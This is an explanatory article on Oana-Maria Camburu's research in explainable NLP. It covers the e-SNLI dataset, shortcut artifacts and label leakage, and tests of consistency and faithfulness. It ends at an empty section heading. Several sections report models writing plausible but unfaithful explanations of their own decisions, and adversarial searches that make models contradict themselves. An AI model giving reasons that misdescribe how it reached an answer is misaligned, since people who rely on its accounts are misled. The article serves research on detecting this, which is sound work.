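# Oana-Maria Camburu's influence on explainable natural language processing

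## Who is Oana-Maria Camburu, and what is e-SNLI?

Oana-Maria Camburu is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on explainable natural language processing, the branch of AI research that looks for human-readable reasons behind the decisions of models that work with text. Much of her work concerns natural language explanations, which give the reasons for a model's decision in free text, as a person might. In 2018, as a doctoral student at Oxford, she and three co-authors released e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each with a label and a human-written explanation of that label. Researchers have since used it to train models that produce explanations for their decisions and to test whether such explanations accurately describe how the model reached them.

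Phil Blunsom and Thomas Lukasiewicz supervised her doctorate at Oxford, for which she wrote the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). She stayed there as a postdoc, then moved to University College London on an Early Career Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust. She is now an assistant professor in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London and is listed on the *People* page of its Centre for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence. Her stated interests have widened. In her biography for the University of Edinburgh seminar *Can AI Models Give Us Correct, Faithful, and Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2023), they were explainability for deep learning, with applications to language and to tasks that combine text and images. By November 2025, in the notice for King's College London NLP's *Thoughts You Can Trust?* (2025), they were explainability, AI safety and alignment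 (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). On her own web page, she lists e-SNLI first among her *Selected publications*.

### Explaining a label in words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (called "neutral"). One pair in e-SNLI has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and a crowd worker wrote the explanation, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

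Another way to explain the same label is to highlight words, here perhaps "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed". Highlights show a reader where to look, but not how the words connect. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave the example of a model whose highlighted words are "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell from these whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even whether it paired "mountain" with "outdoors". A sentence states the link and its direction. However, a model can write anything in free text, while highlights are restricted in form. Siegel, Heess and colleagues, including Camburu, note in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) that this restriction makes it easier to measure whether highlights are true of the model.

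Suppose a model labels the pair about the stick a contradiction and outputs the worker's sentence as its reason. Researchers in the field would call this explanation plausible, because most readers would find it convincing. It is faithful only if it describes how the model actually reached the label. If "empty-handed" occurred mostly in contradictions in the training data, the model may have chosen the label from that word alone, regardless of the stick. The explanation would then be unfaithful, even though it gives a good reason for the label.

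In her thesis, Camburu distinguishes correctness from plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is correct if it gives a valid argument for the true label, regardless of what the model did. In her Edinburgh seminar, she called for explanations that are correct, faithful and consistent, meaning that a model's explanations do not contradict one another. Researchers still apply the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to large language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these models' explanations of their own decisions highly plausible but "questionably faithful", although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations help predict what a model will do.

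### The shortcut in SNLI

The sentence pairs and labels in e-SNLI come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2015. They showed crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

That procedure left patterns in the hypotheses that help predict the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf classifier, which treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It could not do inference without the premises, yet it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. To write contradictions, workers had often used words such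 as "nobody" or "never". For entailment, they had replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral, they had added a purpose or an adjective that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example answer for two dogs running through a field.

Deleting the easy examples may not help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Researchers are still trying to reduce models' reliance on these shortcuts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes one training method intended to do so.

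A correct label on SNLI was weak evidence that a model had understood anything. With e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues asked for the reason as well, expecting word statistics to be much less help in producing a good reason than a good label. They also hoped that models would learn better from explanations than from labels alone, and that users would find sentences easier to judge than formal notation. Little data existed for this work. One earlier collection, for elementary science questions, had 1,680 question-and-explanation pairs, and another covered only mathematical problems.

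### Collecting the explanations

Camburu recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why the label fit the two sentences.

Workers annotated each pair in two steps, because free text is hard to check. They first highlighted the words they thought essential. For entailment, they had to mark at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. Workers tended to focus on details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, but a pair is neutral because the hypothesis contains something the premise does not settle.

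They then wrote the explanation, using at least half of the highlighted words and some others, because an explanation has to connect the highlighted words. The web form rejected anything shorter than three tokens (roughly, words) and any copy of the premise or hypothesis. The instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their own. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a bare remark that the people in question might not be female.

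Workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. They wrote an average of 86 explanations each (the thesis corrects the 2018 paper's figure of 860), with a standard deviation of 403, so a fairly small group must have written a large share of the dataset.

Some workers wrote explanations that explained nothing, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]," which fits every neutral pair. Camburu listed such templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten character edits of one, and sent the matches back for rewriting. They made up 11% of the total.

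She then graded a random sample of 1,000 by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. Entailment's rate was higher partly because its explanations had to cover every part of the hypothesis that needed support, with partial credit for covering some, whereas one good argument was enough for the other two labels. Also, in many entailment pairs the hypothesis nearly repeats the premise, and workers who had little to explain just restated it.

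### The 2018 experiments

The models in the 2018 paper are recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. They are far smaller than current language models. The paper's set-ups have remained more useful than its scores, which are now of historical interest.

In the first experiment, Camburu and colleagues repeated the hypothesis-only test with explanations. A network given only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. A network of the same design, trained to write explanations, scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit included. The researchers concluded that the shortcuts are about ten times harder to exploit for explanations than for labels.

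The result is convincing evidence that explanations depend much more on the premise than labels do, but the factor of ten is less convincing because picking one of three labels is far easier than composing a sentence, with or without shortcuts. A fairer comparison is with a similar network that sees both sentences. The first such model in the paper labelled 80 of the same 100 pairs correctly and explained 34.68% of those 80 correctly, or about 28 pairs. Access to the premise thus raised correct labels from 66 to 80 and correct explanations from about 7 to about 28, a factor of about four.

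That first model works in the order known as predict-then-explain. One part of it turns premise and hypothesis into two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and joins them with their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. A classifier picks the label from this combined list. A second network, the decoder, starts from the same list and from the chosen label and writes the explanation one word at a time. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

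L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

The weight α keeps the explanation error, which adds up over many words, from dominating the label error. A value of 0.6 gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

In the reverse order, explain-then-predict, one network generates an explanation from the two sentences, and a separate network predicts the label from that explanation alone. This is feasible on e-SNLI because the wording of an explanation usually reveals the label. Given only the human explanations, the second network predicted the right label 96.83% of the time. Such label leakage later became an objection to the dataset.

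| Model | Label accuracy, SNLI test set | Correct explanations, among correctly labelled pairs in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none written |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, without attention | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Adding explanations after the label caused essentially no loss of accuracy. Putting them first lowered accuracy by a little over two percentage points but made the explanations much better. The order doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the models differed in other ways too. The researchers selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy alone, and the explain-then-predict models for how well they fitted the human explanations. The best model also had attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the input, and this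 accounts for roughly half of the thirty-point gain. With only about 80 graded explanations per model, the remaining fifteen points are close to the largest difference that chance could plausibly produce.

Hand grading was necessary because the standard automatic measure of word overlap gave the predict-then-explain model about the same score as human writers, even though two thirds of the model's explanations were wrong. The grading was strict enough that an explanation saying three firemen "are putting out of a subway station" scored zero, although replacing "putting" with "coming" would have made it correct.

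The explanations were much less accurate on other datasets. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset drawn from many genres of speech and writing, the predict-then-explain model labelled 57.16% of pairs correctly without further training, compared with 57.00% for the model that had never seen explanations. In a sample of 100 pairs, 1.92% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct, and most of the rest were nonsense or off topic. On SICK-E, a simpler dataset closer to SNLI, 30.64% of such explanations were correct. Training on explanations helped modestly when the researchers reused the network's sentence representations for ten other language tasks, with a significant improvement on four and a significant loss on one.

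Siegel and colleagues, who include Camburu, credit the 2018 paper with coining the names of the two orders. They write that explain-then-predict was "later referred to as chain-of-thought", the now common practice of having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. Both methods put the explanation before the answer, but a language model that writes a chain of thought can still draw on the question when it answers, while the 2018 label network received only the explanation.

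### Correct explanations and faithful ones

These experiments score a model's output against the true label (label accuracy), a valid argument for that label (the hand grades), and human wording (the overlap score). None of these scores is based on how the model reached its decision, so none can measure faithfulness.

In one graded example, the premise describes a doctor and "her" assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a sandwich. One of the models labelled the pair a contradiction and wrote "A man is not a woman." This explanation received full marks. The grade did not depend on whether the model had compared the man with the female doctor or had merely produced a sentence that fits many contradictions.

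A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. The predict-then-explain model was given a description of three hooded men standing in a street facing a camera. It judged that they were not necessarily posing for a picture, and explained that being in the middle of a street does not mean posing. The label was wrong and the explanation scored zero, but the explanation may still have accurately described how the model reached its decision.

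The models' design gives some reason to doubt that the explanations reflect how the classifier chose its labels. Camburu notes in her thesis that the decoder in predict-then-explain cannot access the classifier's inner workings. It receives the label and the same input features, and writes an explanation that fits them. Labels and explanations seem disconnected on MultiNLI, where label accuracy was well above chance but the explanations made no sense.

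Explain-then-predict is better placed to give faithful explanations, because the label depends on the explanation. Siegel and colleagues call this dependence causal faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes how the model decides. Causal faithfulness does not guarantee explanatory faithfulness. The word "nobody" in the hypothesis could in effect lead the explaining network to contradiction before it generates a plausible explanation to match. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues wrote that explaining first gives more reason to trust that a correct label comes "for the right reasons". In her thesis two years later, Camburu claimed only that it makes faithful explanations more likely, and she listed how to verify them as an open question.

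The training data cannot show whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its decision. The workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations explained why a label is right, without seeing any model's decision, so a network that learns to imitate them learns what a person would say about the sentences.

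## How was e-SNLI used, and what are the objections to explanation research built on such data?

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) identifies three ways researchers use human-written explanations: to help a model learn a task, to teach it to explain its own predictions, and to score the explanations it produces. Researchers have used e-SNLI for all three. Of the 65 datasets the paper reviews, e-SNLI has the most examples with free-text explanations, about twice as many as the next largest.

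### From training data to benchmark

Two systems from 2020 were trained on e-SNLI in different ways. For *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) sorted the dataset's explanations by label and fine-tuned a copy of the language model GPT-2 on each group. Given a new pair of sentences, the three copies each generate an explanation for a different label: entailment, contradiction or neutral. A separate network then uses these explanations to predict the label. WT5, by Sharan Narang and colleagues, is simpler because a single language model, T5, outputs the label and the explanation together. This joint design became the most common for free-text explanations, according to Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*.

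Camburu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the words workers highlighted before writing their explanations could also help train or evaluate methods that mark the important parts of an input. ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses these highlights for evaluation. It compares them with a model's highlights, and separately checks whether the words the model highlighted are enough for its prediction and whether the prediction stays the same without them.

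Explanations are expensive to collect, so later researchers asked how few a model needs. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, built a benchmark called FEB from e-SNLI and three other datasets. A model gets 48 training examples and faces 350 test examples, and the procedure is repeated over 60 random splits. Crowd workers then judge whether the explanations justify the answer, on a four-step scale that the researchers convert to a score from 0 to 100. On e-SNLI, the scores were:

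| Writer of the explanation | All labels | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with about 3 billion parameters | 41.6 | 27.1 | 46.8 | 50.9 |
| GPT-3 | 42.4 | 27.1 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| e-SNLI's crowd workers | 77.4 | 63.5 | 87.9 | 82.5 |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The low human score for entailment remains more relevant, because it fits the high error rate Camburu found for that label when she graded the dataset. The models' scores also cover only the examples they labelled correctly, which were 87.4% for T5 and 65.4% for GPT-3. *ZARA* (2023), which uses FEB in its own experiments, warns that this restriction may overestimate the quality of a model's explanations.

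*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) uses e-SNLI in a similar way, taking 100 explained examples per label and treating the rest of the training set as unlabelled. Such work uses e-SNLI mostly as a test and leaves nearly all of its half a million training explanations unused.

At the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, Camburu and Zeynep Akata, then at the University of Tübingen, gave a tutorial called *Natural-XAI*, their name for AI systems that learn from natural language explanations and generate their own. Akata covered computer vision. They argued that ordinary users would find sentences easier to understand than other kinds of explanation, and cited a study in which few of 197 data scientists could accurately describe the visualisations that interpretability tools produced. They also hoped users could question a system, as a passenger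 might ask a self-driving car whether it would have stopped on an empty road. Their list of unsolved problems already included much of the criticism of the field, such as faithfulness, automatic evaluation and the cost of collecting explanations.

### Was explain-then-predict the first chain of thought?

Siegel and colleagues treat explain-then-predict as an early name for chain of thought. They correctly trace the name to the 2018 paper, which called one of its set-ups ExplainThenPredict and the opposite order PredictAndExplain.

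The idea of training a model to write out its reasoning predates e-SNLI. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues released about 100,000 algebra problems with solutions written out in words, and trained a model to generate such solutions as it worked out the answer. The 2018 e-SNLI paper describes this work as specific to mathematics and hard to transfer to general language understanding. Yet a worked solution is closer to a modern chain of thought than an e-SNLI explanation is, because it proceeds in steps, while a typical e-SNLI explanation is a single sentence.

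A 2019 system by Nazneen Rajani and colleagues also came closer to chain of thought than the 2018 design, because its answering network received the question as well as the generated explanation. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large language models give better answers when prompted to write out their reasoning first, whereas Camburu and her co-authors had found a small loss of accuracy. Camburu and her co-authors therefore have a good claim to the name and to an early comparison of the two orders, but not to the idea or to the result that made chain of thought popular.

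### Templates and label leakage

Many e-SNLI explanations follow a few patterns. Workers often explained entailment with "X implies Y", neutral with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and contradiction with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, listed the most common patterns by hand for a test of consistency. Only 2.6% of a model's explanations for the SNLI test set had neither a listed pattern nor a negation such as "not". In her thesis, Camburu writes that the patterns also match most of the human explanations.

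Critics could take these templates to mean that the workers filled in forms instead of explaining. Camburu replies that nobody imposed the templates and that they are a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović largely agree. They point out that she had already removed explanations matching 56 uninformative templates, and they ask how the 28 that remained differ. One difference is that the removed templates mostly repeated a whole sentence, whereas the remaining ones pick out the words that matter. For example, "Not every patient is a man" follows a template, but it still explains why surgery on a patient need not be surgery on a man. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that researchers first study how people naturally explain a task, then build any structure they find into the collection process.

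This is a good defence of the templates as explanations, but it doesn't address label leakage. If each label has its own phrasing, a model can infer the label from the phrasing and ignore the content. Using T5, Wiegreffe and colleagues recovered 97.67% of labels from the explanations alone, slightly more than the 2018 classifier's 96.83%. Adding the premise and hypothesis raised this only to 98.72%. On one version of CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%.

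Leakage is a particular problem for explain-then-predict, whose appeal is that the label depends on the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar argue that the first network must determine a label before it can write an explanation of the right form. The second network then only has to recognise the form. If so, the label is determined before the explanation is written, even though the explanation comes first in the output.

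NILE's three explanations were meant to prevent this, but the final network can take another shortcut when it also sees the premise and hypothesis. It can recognise that an explanation is of the entailment type, ignore its content, and judge entailment from the premise and hypothesis alone. Kumar and Talukdar therefore added training examples in which the network had to score the right explanation above randomly chosen explanations of the same type. They acknowledge that other biases may remain, and suggest swapping or removing explanations to see whether the label changes.

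### Adjusting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to measure what an explanation contributes beyond giving away the answer. They start from simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer is usually a second language model trained to predict the first model's outputs from the input, the explanation or both.

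For each example, they record whether the observer is right (1) or wrong (0) with the input alone, and again with the input and explanation together. The difference is the explanation's effect:

effect = correct(input and explanation) − correct(input alone)

It is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They then show the observer the explanation alone. If it still predicts the output, they count the explanation as leaking. Finally, they average the effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and take the midpoint:

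LAS = ½ · (average effect if leaking + average effect if not leaking)

Suppose that 9,700 of 10,000 explanations leak and improve the observer's accuracy by 5 percentage points, while the other 300 mislead the observer and reduce accuracy by 3 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 4.76 points because most of the explanations leak. The adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is a gain of 1 point.

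The adjustment made a large difference on e-SNLI. For a T5 version of the 2018 predict-then-explain model, the observer predicted 99.97% of outputs when it had the explanations, but the adjusted score was only 4.34 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Human explanations scored 4.31. A model that wrote its explanations without first being given its own label scored −15.83, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer.

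Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer will often reveal the answer. But they estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, and their method is weaker on such data because a few hundred unusual examples determine half the score. When three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the language model's (0.53), but the effects they measured for individual explanations correlated less well (0.29).

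The method usefully corrects raw simulatability and shows that a high raw score can mean little. But it still measures whether an explanation helps someone predict an output, which is not quite the same as whether the explanation describes the process behind that output.

### Why automatic scores fail

In 2018, researchers usually scored generated explanations with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences a text shares with human-written references. Camburu and colleagues compared the third human explanation of each test pair with the first two and got a BLEU score of 22.51. Their predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 against the same references. Their best explain-then-predict model scored 27.58, well above the human score, although about a third of its graded explanations were wrong.

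People can explain the same label in many correct ways, so low overlap with a reference explanation doesn't mean that an explanation is bad. High overlap can also be misleading, because, as Hase and colleagues note, when a model chooses the wrong label, BLEU scores are higher for an explanation of the correct label than for one that supports the model's choice. In their experiments, two T5 models had nearly identical BLEU scores on e-SNLI, 19.54 and 19.41, but their adjusted simulatability scores were −15.83 and 4.34.

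Newer measures that compare meaning did somewhat better. Marasović and colleagues chose one of these, BERTScore, for FEB because it had the highest correlation with human ratings among the ten measures in the largest comparison available to them, although that correlation was still weak.

Researchers have therefore evaluated explanations by hand, usually reading 50 to 100 of them. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, calls this slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate. If half of 100 explanations are correct, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, enough to hide a real difference between two systems. Abzianidze credits e-SNLI as the first significant step towards explainable natural language inference, but concludes that it is not a reliable benchmark.

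One reply is to improve the human evaluation. Marasović and colleagues had three raters judge each of 360 examples per model, which brought the standard error on e-SNLI down to about two points. Agreement among the raters was moderate or substantial. This is affordable for one paper, but it doesn't give later researchers a fixed test to rerun on their own models.

Abzianidze would instead replace free-text explanations with formal proofs, which a program can compare step by step. His theorem prover, LangPro, reached 84% accuracy on the simple inference dataset SICK, and he estimates that it could supply proofs for at least 20,000 problems from existing datasets. Formal proofs would make scoring much more reliable, but they would restrict the data to problems the prover can solve. They would also remove the main attraction of e-SNLI, that people can explain in their own words whatever reasoning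 a problem needs.

### How the instructions shaped the explanations

Camburu asked for explanations that make sense without the two sentences they explain. This was reasonable for her purposes, but Wiegreffe and Marasović worry that researchers will mistake such choices for requirements of any good explanation. "She could be the babysitter" might be a perfectly good answer to a colleague who has just read the sentences, but unlike "Child does not imply daughter", it doesn't make sense without them.

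The leakage figures suggest that e-SNLI's requirement for self-contained explanations had a large effect. Adding the original sentences improved performance by about one point on e-SNLI, compared with twelve on CoS-E, and Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gain on e-SNLI to this requirement. A two-stage system that works well on e-SNLI may therefore fail on data collected without it.

The highlighting rules caused a different problem: workers marked only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, so the marked words do not justify the label by themselves. Someone who sees only the words about a man running on a sidewalk cannot tell whether the premise mentions running. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise against using highlights like these to evaluate models, which is a direct objection to part of how benchmarks such as ERASER use the dataset.

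Workers also had to explain a label that others had chosen, whether or not they agreed with it. Disagreement is common in this task. When Hase and two co-authors tried to guess the human labels in a sample of SNLI, they got only about 70% right. A worker who doubts a label can still write a justification, but it may be little more than a guess. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking whether the explainer agrees with the label.

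They also criticize e-SNLI for having a small pool of annotators, whose habits a model could learn. Their evidence is the 2018 paper's uncorrected average of 860 explanations per worker, which is ten times the true figure. The uneven division of work among the annotators is a better reason for that worry.

None of this settles whether the explanations are useful. In FEB, raters found the human-written explanations much more convincing than those generated by the models of the time. But Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of crowd workers' ratings was whether an explanation gave away the answer. They also tried several methods of training on human explanations, but none significantly improved task accuracy. Researchers have also looked for substitutes for human-written explanations. Marasović and colleagues describe a 2022 project by Wiegreffe and others in which GPT-3 generated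 several candidate explanations from a few good examples, and another model filtered out those that people would probably find unacceptable.

### A person's reasons and the model's

The most basic problem is that training a model to imitate people's reasons rewards plausible explanations, even when they are unfaithful. Better instructions and scores would not solve this.

The developers of WT5 warn that their model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation", in a passage that Wiegreffe and colleagues quote. A large network can learn to label and to explain almost separately. Hase and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2018 paper, which described its generated sentences as justifications of the model's decisions based on tests that measured only plausibility.

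One reply is that labelling and explaining may be connected in practice. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this in two ways. They added noise to see whether the label and the explanation deteriorated at similar noise levels. They also used the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each input word, to check whether the same words mattered for both. T5 did well on both tests for e-SNLI and CoS-E, which is evidence that labelling and explaining are not wholly separate skills. But two outputs can depend on the same words in different ways, and the researchers present such a link as necessary for faithfulness, not as proof of it.

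Camburu has repeatedly conceded the main point, that plausible explanations are not necessarily faithful. In the slides for their tutorial, she and Akata make this distinction and say that a model may learn to write correct explanations regardless of how it finds its answers. They also argue that a plausible explanation can help a person make a decision, whatever its origin, and that a model that gives correct explanations may deserve more trust because these are harder than labels to produce from word statistics.

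The first defence is sound when the user can check the argument independently. The second is weaker because the part of the network that chose the label could have relied on a shortcut, even if a correct explanation is some evidence that the part that wrote it used the premise.

Some tasks also lack good human explanations for a model to imitate. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite detecting deception and predicting whether someone will reoffend, which people struggle to explain even after intensive training. Camburu and Akata raise the same difficulty for scientific discovery, where a model might find a pattern before anyone knows the reason for it.

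By 2025, Siegel and colleagues, including Camburu, were citing this objection as one reason to study newer models. They write that if people and language models solve a task differently, imitating human explanations might give no faithful insight into the model's decisions. Of the 75 models they tested, 41 were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and such models can often explain an answer when asked. e-SNLI still supplied some of the sentence pairs, but the researchers checked the models' explanations against changes in each model's own predictions, so they did not need the crowd workers' explanations as the standard.

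## How do the tests of consistency and faithfulness work, and what did they find?

Researchers rarely know a model's actual reasons for an answer, so Camburu and her co-authors test its explanations indirectly. They change the input, then compare the model's new answer and explanation with the old ones.

### Making a model contradict itself

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues looked for explanations that contradict each other. They tested the best explain-then-predict model from the 2018 paper. For each explanation it gave on the SNLI test set, they kept the premise and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the model contradict itself:

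1. A program writes statements that contradict the explanation. It deletes "not", or moves the content into another label's template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to hypotheses, takes the premise and one of these statements and generates a hypothesis likely to produce it.
3. The original model labels and explains the new pair of sentences.
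4. The program compares the new explanation with the statements from the first step, and records a contradiction only if one of them matches word for word.

One premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." Given "The guy is outside", it answered contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

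The search produced 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and judged 82 of the generated hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs from 9,824 test items, or 4.5%. The true number could be higher because the program only looked for contradictions in certain wordings. Such contradictions are hard to find without a systematic search. The researchers made three attempts by hand and found none.

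A contradiction is a sign that something is wrong, but not necessarily that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a model is asked two questions about a photograph of a dog. It says there is an animal because there is a dog, but says there is no husky because there is no dog. It may have recognised the dog when answering the first question and missed it when answering the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in the decision. The snowboarding case may be similar. That model's label depends only on its explanation, so the false claim about snowboarding probably did lead to the wrong label. Consistency does not prove faithfulness either, because a model could give the same false reason every time.

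*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Camburu co-wrote, replaced the label templates with antonyms and unrelated nouns from a database of common-sense facts. On one model, the search took 40 minutes instead of ten days and found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test items, up from 2.19%. Models with better-rated explanations did not always produce fewer contradictions, but adding relevant facts to the input reduced contradictions in every model tested.

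### Inserting a word that changes the decision

The counterfactual test checks faithfulness more directly. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into an input until the model's decision changed. The two inputs differ only in those words, so a faithful explanation of the new decision should mention them. The researchers counted explanations that didn't mention them as unfaithful.

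In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction. The new answer makes sense because the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out the colour.

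To find words to insert, the researchers trained a copy of T5 to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label, then had it fill the gaps for a different label. They also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They made up to 16 attempts per item with each method. The table combines the results of both methods and gives the range across four kinds of model, all built on T5. In ComVE, a model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

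| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the decision | Unfaithful explanations, among those items | Unfaithful explanations, among all test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These figures count an item if any of up to 32 insertions exposes an omission, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts could expose more omissions. An inserted word might also change the decision indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, but they argue that the explanation should mention the word even then. Despite these caveats, explanations that so often omit the only change to the input are hard to defend.

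The results also gave little support to Camburu's expectation that explaining first would make faithful explanations more likely. On all three datasets, an explain-then-predict set-up with two networks gave unfaithful explanations more often than a single network trained to explain and label, although the difference was only half a point on ComVE. Unlike in the 2018 design, the second network also received the original input, so it could predict the label without using the explanation.

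The same paper includes an input reconstruction test, which turns an explanation back into an input for the model. If an explanation gives sufficient reasons for a decision, those reasons alone should lead the model to the same decision. The template wording in e-SNLI let the researchers turn many explanations back into sentence pairs. From "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat", they built the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model had labeled the original pair neutral but labeled this one an entailment.

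By this test, 7.7% to 9.7% of e-SNLI items had unfaithful explanations. However, the researchers could reconstruct an input for fewer than half of the items, and among those the rate was about 17% to 24%. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether the model still picked the same sentence as nonsense, and 22.7% to 40.3% of explanations failed. They could not find workable rules for CoS-E, so this test is much harder to apply to new tasks than the counterfactual one.

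### Explanations that mention everything

A model can pass the counterfactual test perfectly by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the copy always includes the inserted word, whether or not that word mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), by Siegel, Heess and colleagues including Camburu, pointed out this flaw and also noted that the test counts only changes in the model's top answer. A word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

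They proposed the correlational counterfactual test instead. For each inserted word, they measure how far the model's probabilities shift, by adding up the absolute changes across all possible answers and halving the total:

shift = ½ · Σ |probability after − probability before|

The shift is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. They also record whether the new explanation mentions the word (1) or not (0). The score is the correlation between the two over many insertions:

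score = correlation(shift, mention)

In one example, the premise has four horses pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, gave "neutral" a probability of 75%. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, it gave "contradiction" a probability of 94.4%, a shift of 0.70. Its explanation was that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. Mentioning "joyous" raises the score, whereas mentioning a word that barely shifted the probabilities would lower it. Copying the whole input therefore no longer helps, because an explanation that mentions every word doesn't show which ones mattered.

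The new test reversed one of the main results. In the table, Llama 2 70B answers before it explains. ECQA is a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions with long human explanations, and the model imitated those explanations.

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the counterfactual test (lower is better) | Correlational score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
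| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations looked best on the old test because they repeated much of the question, and they mentioned the inserted word about as often when it made no difference as when it did. The e-SNLI explanations were shorter and more selective, but a correlation of 0.411 is moderate, and the explanations still missed many influential words.

When Llama 2 70B explained first, its score fell to 0.304 on e-SNLI and 0.038 on ECQA, but rose to 0.238 on ComVE. As in the 2023 study, neither order was consistently more faithful.

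### When few words matter

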